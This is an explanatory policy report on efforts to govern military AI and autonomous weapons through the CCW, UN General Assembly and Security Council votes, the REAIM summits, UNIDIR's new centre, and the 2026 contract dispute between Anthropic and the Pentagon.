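An open-ended mandate can still lead to a treaty. In 2002 the CCW parties told an earlier expert group to negotiate an "instrument" on explosive remnants of war without deciding whether it would be binding. A year later they adopted it as Protocol V. But that protocol mostly concerns clearing unexploded munitions after a war, which is a much smaller sacrifice for armies than giving up a weapon.

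### What the conference adopted

Under the mandate, the expert group must draw up by consensus an instrument that specifies how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should put that law into practice. The group will also consider whether the law needs further development. In its report to the 2028 annual meeting, it must recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

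Supporters of a treaty will therefore need consensus at least three times: in the group on the text, in the group on the recommendation, and among the parties in 2028. The group will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and its chair will brief the annual meeting of 10 to 12 November. The group has 20 formal meeting days in two years. The seven states had asked for 25 days in one year, Peru had asked for 30 in two years, and even the American plan allowed 30 before the first version was due.

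Press reports disagreed about what else the conference had adopted. EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026) reported that there was a final declaration, but the article was published on Friday afternoon, more than twelve hours before the conference ended. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, the adopted version of the final document records that the parties could not agree on the part of the declaration that serves as its preamble and dropped that part. The parties formally endorsed the September text, budgeted $348,700 for ten days of meetings and added one full-time post to the convention's small support unit.

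The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass could be seen as half empty, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The more hopeful view has some support, because the group now has to write the instrument itself and give an opinion on its legal form, neither of which the previous mandate required. But Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and In den Bosch said in March, according to ThePrint, that states would realistically miss that date. States have not yet agreed to start negotiating.

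### What the figure of 98 states measures

Campaigners often cite the number of governments on their side. The best-known figure comes from *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, which Stop Killer Robots published halfway through the review conference.

The campaign compiled the figure from governments' positions, and the conference held no vote. The figure includes both governments that want to ban all weapons that target people and those that are merely willing to negotiate. It doesn't show how many agree on what a treaty should prohibit or how many would ratify one.

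The count of 98 may also include states that have no say in the CCW. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, and 66 of them were parties to the convention. If the later count includes a similar share of non-parties, dividing 98 by the 128 parties overstates the majority. The two counts were also based on different questions, so the difference between them doesn't show that 28 governments changed their minds in three months.

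Even so, the campaign's count of 98 would have to be far too high for the true number to be a minority, and both Løvold's account and the Swissinfo report also describe broad support for negotiations. The count is good evidence that most parties wanted to negotiate, but it is little evidence about the chances of a treaty, because any of the other 30 or so parties could veto one.

### The case for the CCW, and the case against it

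The main argument for staying in the CCW is that the major military powers belong to it. The United States, Russia, China and India all accepted the September text, and a treaty they reject would not restrict their weapons. Some supporters of a treaty share this view. South Africa asked for a negotiating mandate but warned that moving the subject to other forums would deepen divisions. South Korea similarly warned of fragmentation.

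The United States, Russia and China have all joined the CCW's protocol against blinding lasers, though they stayed out of the mine ban. Blinding lasers were an easier case because no army depended on them. Armed forces already rely on automated air defences and are investing heavily in drones that need less help from a pilot.

Opponents of the consensus rule reply that membership is worth little if the same powers can delay a decision indefinitely. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, argues that consensus has turned "from an aspiration to a requirement without which action is impossible". Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the CCW has passed no new law on weapons in 30 years. The parties did adopt Protocol V in that time, but they last agreed new limits on the use of a weapon in 1996.

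The veto also gives a state more power than it needs to protect itself. Russia could let the others write a protocol on autonomous weapons and then not join it, just as 17 of the 128 parties had still not joined the protocol on blinding lasers in May 2026. Russia probably prefers to block a protocol because a treaty would put political pressure on every army that uses such weapons, including those whose states never signed, and could in time influence customary law.

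States other than the military powers can also use the veto. In 2011 about 50 states rejected a US-backed protocol on cluster munitions because it would have permitted weapons that many of them had already banned in a treaty made outside the CCW. Supporters of strict rules could likewise reject a weak text on autonomous weapons in 2028.

Changing the voting rule would not remove the disagreement. With majority voting, the parties could probably have launched negotiations in November, but they could not have made Russia or the United States ratify the result. The choice is between rules that the leading military powers accept, which may be weak or never be agreed, and stronger rules that would at first bind mainly the countries that want them. In den Bosch warned in March that some states might choose a breakaway treaty if the CCW's parties failed to agree.

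Panama has suggested using Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference to consider a new protocol. Russia and the United States could therefore not prevent a conference from opening. But Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", which states adopted by consensus in 1980.

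## What can the UN General Assembly and the Security Council do?

The UN General Assembly can request reports, convene meetings and start treaty negotiations, and Russia and the United States cannot stop it on their own. On military AI, it has requested reports and convened meetings but has not started treaty negotiations. The Security Council has stronger powers, but so far it has only debated the subject.

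The General Assembly addresses military AI mainly through two annual resolutions, which begin as drafts in the First Committee. Austria leads the one on autonomous weapons, and the Netherlands and South Korea lead the one on military AI more broadly. A separate resolution concerns AI in nuclear command and control.

### Austria's resolutions on autonomous weapons

In its first resolution on the problem, in December 2023, the Assembly stressed that it was urgent and asked Secretary-General António Guterres to collect views on it. Seventy-three states sent submissions for his report, which he published in July 2024.

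The second resolution, in 2024, led to two days of informal consultations in New York in May 2025. According to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), this was the first meeting on autonomous weapons at UN headquarters that states had formally mandated. Meeting in New York made it easier for small countries to take part, because every UN member has a mission there but not all have one in Geneva. In addition, more than 60 UN members don't belong to the CCW.

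The 96 states that attended discussed subjects that get little attention in Geneva, where the CCW talks focus on the law of war. These included police use of autonomous weapons, which is mainly a matter of human rights law, and the spread of the weapons to armed groups. But most of the states still considered the CCW the best forum for now.

The third resolution, in 2025, was more cautious about procedure. The Assembly called on the CCW's parties to complete their elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations" and encouraged further exchanges, but did not schedule any. Bruun and colleagues conclude that states were waiting for the outcome of the CCW talks in Geneva. Although the Assembly can outvote Russia and the United States, it thus left the next step to the CCW, which cannot.

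None of these three resolutions prohibits a weapon or opens treaty negotiations. The First Committee approved a fourth resolution in autumn 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

### The Dutch and South Korean resolutions on military AI

The Assembly's first resolution on military AI, in December 2024, encouraged states to voluntarily share knowledge with developing countries. It also asked the Secretary-General for a report on states' views, focused on areas other than autonomous weapons, according to a United Nations meeting record. This focus avoids duplicating the separate process on autonomous weapons, but a single attack can involve both subjects. For example, software like Maven might find a launcher that an autonomous munition then strikes.

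In 2025 the Assembly followed up by convening three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. According to a United Nations transcript, when the Dutch representative introduced the draft, the sponsors said they did "not presume a fixed endpoint".

That open-endedness probably helped attract support. Another 66 states co-sponsored the military AI resolution in 2025, compared with 30 for Austria's. Poland and Türkiye co-sponsored the military AI resolution but abstained on Austria's. Governments can support the former and agree to discuss military AI without accepting that the discussion should end in a treaty, whereas Austria's text mentions future negotiations.

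On 30 October 2026 the First Committee approved a third resolution with 171 votes in favour. Nguyen (2026) reports in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* that it provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use. The phrase suggests more regular talks than a single three-day meeting, but a dialogue need not produce rules. The 2024 and 2025 resolutions place no new binding limits on an officer using Maven or Lavender.

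### What states told the Secretary-General

Guterres published the report on military AI in June 2025. It summarises 49 submissions, only 31 of them from states. 73 states wrote about autonomous weapons, and Bruun and colleagues take the difference as a sign that governments have more capacity to address that subject, or more developed positions on it. Six months later, 167 states voted for the follow-up resolution, so most of its supporters had not contributed a national view to the report.

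States expected AI to increase speed and accuracy and to make fewer errors than humans. They also worried that it would shorten the time for targeting decisions, weaken human control, widen the gap between strong and weak armies, and cause unintended escalation. Many thought the greatest danger was software that supports decisions to use force.

Many states wanted rules that cover a system's whole life, from design and purchase to use on the battlefield. Such rules could matter more than another rule about the final decision, which would not have corrected the outdated record behind the Minab strike. Data governance might have corrected it, and is one of eleven subjects that states proposed for future talks. Others include common definitions, systems that directly support combat, and national regulation of companies.

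Some contributors valued initiatives outside the UN, such as REAIM and the Political Declaration, but warned that they could fragment the debate and undermine more inclusive efforts. Guterres recommended "a dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI and suggested that regions develop their own measures to increase transparency and confidence. The report didn't settle what the process should produce.

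### How states voted

The First Committee votes on a draft in October or November, and the full Assembly (the plenary) votes some weeks later. The table lists votes in favour, against and abstaining, in that order. For 2026, it gives only the committee votes in favour.

| Year | Autonomous weapons, committee | Autonomous weapons, plenary | Military AI, committee | Military AI, plenary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
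| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | No resolution | No resolution |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | 165–2–6 | 159–2–5 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | 166–5–5 | 167–5–5 |
| 2026 | 163 in favour | – | 171 in favour | – |

Comparing a committee vote with a plenary vote can easily suggest a trend that isn't there. In 2023, votes for Austria's text fell from 164 in committee to 152 in the plenary weeks later, on 22 December, mostly because ten fewer states took part. In 2024, they rose from 161 to 166. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, attributes the increase to yes votes in the plenary from Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada.

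The share of participating states voting in favour has barely changed. Austria's resolutions received 90% to 93% support in each of the six votes from 2023 to 2025, and the military AI resolutions received 94% to 96% in each of their four votes. The rise from 156 to 163 votes in favour on autonomous weapons in committee in 2026 may likewise be due more to higher attendance than to states being persuaded.

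Some countries have changed their positions, however. India voted against the 2023 draft in committee, according to the United Nations record, and abstained in the 2024 plenary. In 2025 it neither opposed the text nor abstained. The same is true of Ukraine, Romania and the three Baltic states, which had abstained in 2024. Israel, by contrast, abstained in 2024 and opposed the text in 2025.

China abstained in the votes on autonomous weapons in all three years, but it neither voted against nor abstained in the 2025 plenary vote on military AI. This fits its cautious support for new rules in Geneva.

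The size of the majority is a poor guide to how much military AI the resolutions could influence. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) pointed out that many of the states that opposed the 2024 text or abstained were investing heavily in the technology. In 2025 the six opponents of Austria's resolution included the United States, Russia and Israel, which have far more experience of using AI in war than most of the 164 supporters.

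### Why the United States changed its vote

In October 2024 the United States was one of 22 sponsors of the first draft resolution on military AI. It also voted for Austria's resolution that year, but in 2025 it voted against both.

American diplomats said that the military AI resolution risked "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) links this objection to President Trump's aim of winning a race for global dominance in AI. The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had already rejected centralised international control of AI at a Security Council debate in September 2025.

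The objection exaggerated what the 2025 resolution did, since the Assembly had created only a three-day meeting and a written summary. It makes more sense as a prediction, because the process has grown each year. The Assembly asked for a report in 2024 and a meeting in 2025, and the committee backed a structured dialogue in 2026. But even a much larger process could not give the UN control over American technology, because the United States could disregard the resolutions and stay out of any treaty.

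The change went well beyond AI. In the same session, the United States demanded votes on resolutions that states had previously adopted by consensus, and opposed others that it had supported or abstained on before, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. Bruun and colleagues suggest that the new administration, rising geopolitical tension and objections to the text explain the votes on autonomous weapons. The broader shift in US voting makes it less likely that different wording would have kept American support.

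### The June 2026 exchanges in Geneva

The informal exchanges, held from 15 to 17 June 2026, were the first UN meeting devoted to military AI as a whole. UNODA opened them to all member and observer states, international and regional organisations, the ICRC, researchers, campaigners and companies. The United States, which had used Maven in the strikes on Iran, did not attend and so did not reply when experts described the system's role.

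Klare reports that the participants discussed options of very different strength. The strongest was a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems, which would prohibit Maven as well as autonomous weapons. Armed forces that have built their targeting around such software would almost certainly refuse the ban.

Another option was a voluntary pledge to exclude AI from decisions involved in killing people. Its effect would depend largely on which decisions count as involved. CENTCOM could say it already complies because humans make the final decision. A critic could reply that software that ranks targets has influenced that decision before any officer sees the list. States also considered exchanging information. This would commit them to the least, but it could still be useful if they shared how they test systems or what they learned from mistaken strikes.

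Russia's representative firmly opposed any binding measures. The participants did not agree on any of the options, but most thought more consultations would be useful. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that governments use the following months to prepare next steps for the Assembly. In October, the First Committee backed the structured dialogue.

The official record is a "written factual summary" that the Assembly instructed UNODA to prepare for the First Committee. States don't have to negotiate such a summary line by line, so it can include proposals that Russia rejects, but it also doesn't commit any government to anything.

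### Could the Assembly start treaty negotiations?

The Assembly could open negotiations on autonomous weapons without the consent of the military powers. Suppose the 98 governments that Stop Killer Robots counts as supporting a binding instrument all voted in favour. Even if the Assembly required a two-thirds majority, opponents would need at least 50 votes to block the proposal, since abstentions don't count. Among the resolutions in the table with full results, none drew more than six votes against. A vote on negotiations would surely attract more opposition, but probably fewer than 50 votes.

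The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, got around a veto in this way. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on it in March 2013, and five days later the Assembly adopted the same treaty by majority vote. It entered into force in 2014, but Russia has never signed it and the United States has never ratified it. The Assembly can therefore adopt a treaty over a state's objection, but it can't make that state join.

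Supporters have so far preferred to wait for the CCW, whose new mandate gives cautious governments a reason to keep waiting until 2028.

### The Security Council's debates

The Council has held at least five formal meetings on AI or new technology in general since 2023. Britain convened the first in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024. In September 2025 South Korea convened a debate that was not meant to produce a decision, and used it to launch *Responsible by Design*, a report by an expert commission set up at the first REAIM summit.

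At another meeting, on 23 September 2026, China's ambassador Fu Cong called for more international cooperation and attention to both development and security, according to CRI's *중국 대표 "AI의 더 나은 방향·더 선한 방향으로의 발전 촉구"* (2026). Most governments could agree to this without changing anything.

Secretary-General Guterres was more specific when he spoke to the Council on 24 November, three days after the CCW conference ended. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he said today's wars had become testing grounds for AI targeting and warned against letting AI become "a convenient alibi to bypass accountability". He again called for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, and recommended using the UN's new bodies on civilian AI to build cooperation.

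These meetings brought military AI before the most powerful governments, including the United States, which did not attend the Geneva exchanges. None of the meetings produced a binding decision on it.

### What the veto prevents

The Security Council can debate AI more easily than it can regulate it because the veto doesn't apply to procedural decisions, such as whether to hold a meeting. Members also take turns as president for a month, when they can arrange a debate on a subject they care about. Britain, the United States and South Korea each arranged one on AI. A formal statement by the president on behalf of the Council is harder to obtain because all fifteen members must agree to it.

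Resolutions are harder still, as two votes on space weapons showed. In April 2024 the United States and Japan proposed a resolution urging states not to develop nuclear weapons for use in orbit, where a treaty already prohibits placing them. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained, but Russia vetoed the draft. The next month, Russia proposed a text against all weapons in space, which failed without a veto because only seven members supported it, two fewer than it needed. The Council could not agree even on a weapon that its members had already banned from orbit, so it is unlikely to agree on limits to software that several of them use every day.

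The veto also protects the permanent members from judgement on their own conduct. The United States could block a resolution holding it responsible for the Minab strike, and Russia could block one on its use of drones in Ukraine. The Assembly can still discuss such cases, and since 2022 it has met automatically after every veto.

Armed groups are a more promising subject for the Council, because a rule against arming them would not have to restrict the permanent members' own forces. In 2004 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from such groups. A similar resolution could require states to control the supply of autonomous weapons or drone guidance kits. It would be harder to enforce, since a group can build a drone from commercial parts and download some of the software. Governments also disagree about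 which groups are terrorists, and permanent members sometimes supply weapons to groups that others want to disarm.

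## What have the summits with industry and researchers achieved?

The REAIM summits have produced three sets of voluntary guidance on military AI. The Netherlands and South Korea, which started the summits, also took the subject to the UN General Assembly. The guidance has become more practical, but fewer governments have endorsed the latest version, and the United States and China have not. The summits also include the companies that build the software. In 2026, a dispute between one of those companies and the Pentagon showed how little a supplier can do to limit a military's use of its product.

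### How REAIM works

A different government hosts each summit. Before each of the last two, the organisers held five regional consultations. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* describes the 2025 round, which UNIDIR ran in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York. Officials discussed what they wanted from the next summit and why their governments had or had not endorsed the earlier documents.

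In each consultation, officials also worked through a fictional scenario with people from companies, universities and campaign groups. Participants chose what assurances to demand before buying an electronic-warfare system, a swarm of surveillance drones or a decision-support system, then discussed how to respond to an incident. An official who has tried to write the purchase conditions for a targeting system will probably notice gaps that they would miss in a debate about principles.

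*The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, an article on the American law and policy site Just Security, describes the programme for the two-day summit in A Coruña. The first day was for sessions on the technology, its military uses and its governance. On the second day, ministers were to finalise the outcome document while everyone else attended other sessions, and the host would then announce which states had endorsed the document. Companies and researchers can therefore influence the discussion, but governments decide the final text.

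REAIM is open to every state except Russia, which the organisers did not invite because of its invasion of Ukraine. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* reports that Russia called the summits "destructive" in June 2026 and accused a narrow group of countries of trying to impose ready-made solutions. Excluding Russia made agreement easier, but the documents lack the support of a state whose army is one of those using AI most heavily in a current war.

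### From general principles to practical steps

The first document from the summits, Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action* (2023), agreed in The Hague, is very general. Its supporters accepted that they "do not and cannot fully comprehend" what AI will do to military affairs, and promised to work to keep humans responsible for decisions. The document also warns that an army may fall behind if it adopts AI too slowly, and may cause accidental harm if it adopts AI without enough testing. It says states should write national strategies and exchange lessons, but leaves the content of those strategies to them.

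In Seoul, governments endorsed a Blueprint for Action with 20 points on international security, responsible use and future governance. According to the text in Digital Watch Observatory's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, armed forces should apply AI responsibly throughout a system's "entire life cycle", from design to retirement. The Blueprint also called for human involvement in decisions about using nuclear weapons. It offered little guidance on how to do any of this, which the organisers of the third summit set out to correct.

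The result was the Pathways to Action, the document that REAIM produced in A Coruña. Under its recommendations, states should:

- train operators on a system before they use it in operations, so that they understand its limits;
- define the uses for which they have tested a system;
- repeat risk assessments as the software or the battlefield changes;
- keep records that investigators can follow, and set up a way to report incidents;
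- consider naming a senior official responsible for military AI.

The document covers decision-support systems, which the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons leave out. It specifies that these systems should support human judgement rather than replace it.

Some of these steps address failures like the one in Minab. Training on the system's limits might have taught CENTCOM's staff not to count on Maven to flag old intelligence. Records of what the software displayed would help investigators find out who relied on what. The document does less to address the school's outdated entry, because its paragraph on data is about protecting information from theft, corruption and manipulation rather than keeping it up to date.

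Everything in the document is voluntary, and many of its recommendations begin with words such as "consider" or "encourage". A government that endorsed it could satisfy a recommendation to consider crisis hotlines by discussing them at one meeting.

| Summit | Document | Main content | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | General commitments and a call for national strategies | 57 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
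| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 20 points, including human involvement in nuclear decisions | More than 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | Practical steps on training, testing, records and transparency | 35 at the summit, 45 by July | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

### Which documents did China endorse?

China endorsed the document from the first summit, in The Hague, but neither of the later ones. In *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters report, Waldersee (2026) wrote that around 60 nations, "excluding China but including the United States", had endorsed a blueprint at the two earlier summits. That is true of Seoul, but the Government of the Netherlands (2023) lists China among the supporters of the Hague document.

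According to Just Security, China rejected the Seoul text mainly because of its passage on nuclear weapons. The A Coruña document doesn't mention nuclear weapons, but China didn't endorse it either. So either China had other objections or it saw little point in accepting commitments that the United States had just declined.

The American position on REAIM changed with the administration. Under President Biden, the United States helped to build REAIM and endorsed its first two documents. The Trump administration rejected "utopian idealism" in favour of "hard-nosed realism" in its military AI strategy of January 2026, and American officials did not take a leading part in the A Coruña summit. The United States has still been less hostile to REAIM than to the UN's work on military AI, which it opposes outright.

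### What the endorsement counts show

On 5 February 2026, 35 of the 85 states at the summit endorsed the Pathways to Action. The total rose to 40 by the end of the month and 45 by early July, according to the host's list in *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The July figure is the better one to compare with the 57 names on the Dutch list from the first summit. By that measure, support fell by about a fifth, rather than the two-fifths implied by the first day's count.

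Membership changed more than the totals suggest. Only 33 of the 57 names on the Dutch list of 2023 are also on the Spanish list of 2026. The 24 missing from the second list include Poland, the three Baltic states, and Iraq, Jordan, Kuwait, Qatar and Yemen. Twelve countries were new in 2026, among them Austria, Ghana, Kenya, Pakistan, the Philippines and Ukraine. Kenya and Pakistan had both hosted consultations the year before, which may have helped persuade them.

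Several delegates told Waldersee that tension between the United States and Europe had made governments hesitant to sign joint agreements. Afina, who advised on the process, said some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma".

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if they cooperated. Suppose two rival armies each score 3 if both limit their AI and 1 if neither does. If only one limits its AI, it scores 0 and its rival scores 4. Each army then gains a point by dropping its limits, whether or not its rival keeps them, so both drop them and score 1 instead of 3.

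This reasoning fits a ban on a useful weapon better than it fits the A Coruña recommendations, because an army that tests its software and trains its operators gains from doing so even if its enemy doesn't. But testing takes time, and a commander who expects a war soon may not want to wait. The list of endorsers only partly supports the idea that fear of Russia held governments back. Poland and the Baltic states are missing, but Finland, which has a long border with Russia, and Ukraine, which is fighting Russia, both endorsed the document.

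### What happened to the Global Commission's advice?

At the 2023 summit the Dutch government launched the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), an expert body with a two-year mandate. The commission published its advice in *Responsible by Design* (2025), five months before the summit in A Coruña. Governments at that summit took note of the report and adopted "responsible by design" as a principle, meaning that designers should build legal and ethical requirements into a system from the start.

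They were more selective about its five core recommendations. The A Coruña text includes two of them, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

| Commission's recommendation | A Coruña document |
|---|---|
| Base military AI on international law and ethical principles | Included |
| Adopt national policies that keep humans responsible throughout a system's life | Included |
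| Agree on a legally binding commitment to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | Absent |
| Set up a permanent mechanism for dialogue | Absent |
| Create a central network of experts to help states build their skills | Absent, though the text promotes regional centres and knowledge-sharing hubs |

The score of two out of five is slightly harsh. Regional centres and lists of contacts could partly substitute for an expert network, and a country may prefer advice from a centre in its own region. RSIS suggests that states were wary of paying for new institutions, which is a reasonable explanation for leaving out the permanent dialogue and the central network.

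It attributes the omission of nuclear weapons to nuclear-armed states' resistance to any conditions on their arsenals. That would explain why they refused a binding agreement, but the United States, which has one of the two largest arsenals, had accepted a non-binding sentence on the subject in Seoul. The governments in A Coruña could have repeated that sentence but chose not to, so the third document is weaker than the second on nuclear weapons.

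The two recommendations that remained were the easiest to accept, because most states already agree that international law applies to AI and that humans are responsible for its use. The other three would have required a new legal duty or a new institution.

### Is REAIM fading?

There is a good case that the summit process is weakening. The third summit was planned for the second half of 2025 but took place months late, and according to RSIS the process lost momentum in the meantime. It was also the first summit to end without the support of either China or the United States. The American withdrawal matters especially because much of the world's AI comes from American companies, and an army that buys its software from them will find it harder to follow practices that the Pentagon ignores.

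REAIM's defenders can point to the General Assembly's annual resolutions on military AI. The Netherlands and South Korea introduced the first one soon after the Seoul summit. Each has won more than 150 votes, over three times the number of governments that endorsed the document at the summit in Spain. China, which refused to endorse the last two summit documents, voted for the 2025 resolution.

Those votes don't show that REAIM's own guidance is popular, because governments that voted for the 2025 resolution were agreeing to a three-day meeting, not to the A Coruña document's recommendations on how to test, buy and use software. Another country might also have brought military AI to the Assembly without REAIM, as Austria had already done with autonomous weapons. But the same two governments introduced the resolution within weeks of their own summit, so the summit and the resolution are clearly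 linked.

RSIS argues that the UN talks complement the summits and so can't explain the loss of endorsements. The organisers did intend them as a complement, but the talks may still draw attention away from the summits, since a foreign ministry with one diplomat working on weapons can't follow every process. Afina reports that many states in the 2025 consultations said they preferred to negotiate with each other at the UN. If the General Assembly becomes the main place for talks between governments, REAIM could be less prominent because its founders succeeded there.

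The summits may also have had some effect inside defence ministries. Governments in the consultations reported progress since 2024 on AI strategies, legal reviews and purchasing rules, and Afina credits the regular regional meetings with encouraging it. This is weak evidence that the meetings caused the progress, because UNIDIR ran the meetings it was assessing, South Korea and Spain paid for the study, and any army that buys AI has its own reasons to write a strategy.

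REAIM still offers access to people who seldom attend arms-control talks, such as engineers, company executives and serving officers. It could also take up practical work that the US-led Political Declaration left unfinished when its meetings stopped in 2025. Whether armies adopt the recommendations will be a better measure of REAIM's success than the number of signatures on a fourth document.

### The next summit

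In February 2026 nobody knew whether there would be a fourth REAIM summit. In June Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, announced at a UN-affiliated conference in Geneva that Kenya would host one in Nairobi, according to Kenya News Agency's *Kenya secures hosting rights for global military AI summit*. Harjani (2026), in *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit*, gives the dates as 7 and 8 April 2027 and expects that Kenya will have to explain what REAIM adds to the other forums.

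The 2027 REAIM summit, in Kenya, will be the first in Africa. Thigo said it would focus on putting responsible AI into practice, helping institutions prepare and building skills, according to CIO Africa's *Kenya To Host Global Military AI Summit In 2027*. That focus would suit countries that expect to buy military AI rather than develop it. Their main protection may be knowing what to ask a supplier, such as where a system was tested and what happens when its data are out of date.

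Harjani and a colleague had already suggested in the RSIS commentary that a future summit move away from outcome documents. Kenya could instead ask the 45 endorsers what they have done, since several of the A Coruña recommendations are easy to check, such as having a responsible official and a procedure for reporting incidents.

### UNIDIR's permanent centre

The summits take place only every year or two. In June 2026 UNIDIR opened a permanent Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in Geneva, which can work between them. According to UNIDIR's *A new home for AI governance* (2026), the centre will study new risks, such as AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, and write guidance for national defence strategies. It also plans a shared glossary, which matters because Geneva delegates spent years on the definition of one type of weapon.

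The centre has the support of all five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, which neither REAIM nor the General Assembly has kept. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, said that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France had all contributed money, according to ABC News. The United States contributed although it opposes the UN's talks on military AI, and Russia contributed although it has no place at REAIM.

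Funding a research centre is much easier for a government than accepting a rule, because the centre can't vote, inspect an army or restrict a weapon. The government risks little and gains some influence over the discussion. The contributions therefore show that the five are willing to keep talking through a neutral body, but not that they agree on any limits on military AI.

UNIDIR scheduled a forum within the centre to launch on 22 October 2026, and now invites governments, companies, international organisations, universities and civil society groups to join. REAIM had been bringing the same kinds of participants together since 2023, although the Associated Press described UNIDIR's forum as the first international forum for the key players in military AI. Unlike REAIM, the forum is permanent and belongs to a UN body, but Geiss was vague about what it would do.

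### A voluntary code for companies

Companies make many of the choices that later affect an attack, such as which images they train a program on and how a screen displays uncertainty. If the program draws the same yellow box around a sure match and a doubtful one, the officer reviewing them can't tell them apart. The law of war has few rules that directly cover such choices.

UNIDIR and the UN human rights office are writing voluntary guidelines, described in UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain*. The guidelines are meant to set out what responsible conduct involves for companies and what governments should look for when they buy. UNIDIR, which was still developing the framework, planned consultations in October 2026 with defence technology firms, software developers, subcontractors and investors.

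Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation have contributed to the guidelines, along with others who chose to remain anonymous. Contributors don't have to endorse or follow them. That makes it easier to get candid advice from companies, but a firm could help to write the guidelines, publicize its role and then ignore them. Outsiders also can't judge how far anonymous contributors have shaped the text in their own interests.

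A government can give the guidelines more force by writing them into its contracts. A defence ministry could refuse to pay for a targeting system until the supplier had documented the system's error rates in the region where the army would use it. This works only if the government wants such conditions, and in 2026 the US government wanted fewer conditions than a supplier did.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

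Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The contract's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon then set "any lawful use" as the only limit it would accept on AI, as Just Security describes. Officials told Anthropic to drop both restrictions, but the company refused.

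On 27 February, the day before the attack on Iran, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Governments normally use that label for suppliers that an enemy might exploit to spy on or sabotage military systems. The Pentagon allowed up to six months to replace the software, so Claude could still be part of Maven during the Iran campaign.

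The Pentagon argued that the law already limits what soldiers may do, and that an elected government should decide which lawful operations to carry out. It added that a private company answers to its owners, and that a commander can't negotiate with it during an attack. Officials said they had no plans for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons without human involvement.

Anthropic replied that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets by themselves. On surveillance, it argued that the law had not kept up with software that can combine scattered, legally purchased data into a detailed picture of a person's life. It also said that the government could choose another supplier but could not punish a company for its views.

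Each side has a good point. It would be odd for a manufacturer to choose a country's military operations. But "lawful" is a weak limit where the law is unsettled, and the United States maintains that the law of war does not prohibit weapons from selecting targets. The Pentagon objected mainly to letting a supplier set the exceptions. If it did not intend to use Claude in the two excluded ways, accepting the exceptions would have made little practical difference.

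Anthropic sued in two courts in March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the president's order and one of the designations, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about the dispute. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Together, the rulings allowed civilian agencies to use Claude and the Pentagon to keep Anthropic out of its contracts. A final judgment could overturn either ruling.

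The litigation is about how far the government may go against a supplier that insists on limits. A supplier's right to propose limits is much less controversial. A supplier can write limits into a contract, then end the contract or sue if the customer breaks them. It can also train a model to refuse certain requests, keep the model on servers it controls, or refuse to sell. Judge Lin's order didn't require the Pentagon to keep using Claude, so an army that dislikes the terms doesn't have to buy.

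Enforcing the limits is harder. A company usually can't see what happens on a classified network, so it may never learn that a customer has broken the terms. People harmed by a strike are not parties to the contract and generally can't enforce it. One company's terms also don't bind its competitors. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the day Hegseth acted against Anthropic. A common industry code could make it harder for a buyer to switch to a less demanding supplier, but only if the leading companies followed it when a large contract was at stake.

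Anthropic's two exceptions also did not cover most military uses of AI. Maven could use Claude to summarise intelligence and suggest targets, because a person approved each strike.

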